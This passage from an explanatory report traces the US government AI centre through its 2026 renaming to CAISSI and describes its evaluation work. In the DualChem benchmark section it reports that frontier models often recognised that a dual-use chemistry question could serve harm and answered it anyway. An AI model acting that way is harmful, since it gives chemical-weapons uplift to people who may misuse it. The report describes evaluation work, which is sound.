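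CAISI also had trouble keeping a leader. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall had resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily.

### "Super Intelligence"

CAISI's next change of name followed a dispute over the term "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace it with "Super Intelligence". His main reason, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, was that today's systems "far exceed" what people imagined when the older term came into use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump had offered his social media followers two options, and that "Super Intelligence" received 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

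By 28 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST gave no date or separate reason for the change on the center's page, but it almost certainly followed from the order. NIST published its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence*, in 2017 under an older name and last changed it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order.

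The center's duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main difference in wording is that it names "NIST staff", rather than the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, as the center's partner on standards.

Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. Trump gave the term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The term therefore officially includes the hospital's scoring software. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the 2024 House bill, said Congress would not use the new term for AI in general. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress to consider,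 but the statutes keep their existing wording until Congress acts.

On the day of the order, the White House also presented an accord with technology companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, a position close to the one he had argued in Paris.

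In early October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the administration's approach to AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. CAISSI's page does not mention the force, and it is too early to say whether Clayton will use the center's tests, direct them or rely on the intelligence agencies. His appointment and the NSA's role under the June order move leadership of AI policy further towards security agencies and away from the Commerce Department.

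### What the center was testing by late 2026

Some work continued under all these names with little interruption. In February 2025, the month Kelly left, AISI agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations and training data. The first result came out on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as designing molecules and planning how to make them. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

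Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67 percent. More worryingly, models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led Scale's research, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem relates more directly to weapons than the biology questions AISI used in 2024, which covered ordinary laboratory work. It is still indirect evidence, because a correct answer does not show that a beginner could follow it with real equipment. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with. Scale offered to repeat the work in any field officials cared about, so the partnership could just as easily have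 produced a test for discrimination.

On 24 November CAISSI published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know or could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft for public comment. Uplift is close to the "marginal risk" that AISI emphasised in the second draft of its misuse guide. The center also published advice on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. This subject seems closer to loss of control than anything Lutnick listed in June 2025.

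Other work has followed the new priorities. In 2026 the center assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It kept working with the UK institute and the international network launched in San Francisco. The network had replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science". In its news list, NIST also reports the center's cooperation with American developers under the Action Plan.

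Two projects could bring the center's methods closer to everyday harms. The center agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI platform. NIST also published a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. Both projects move toward what the civil society groups that met AISI in 2024 had asked for, which was attention to what happens where people use AI. When helping to choose a model for government staff, the center's evaluators could compare how it treats different groups of citizens, but the center's published duties still don't include this.
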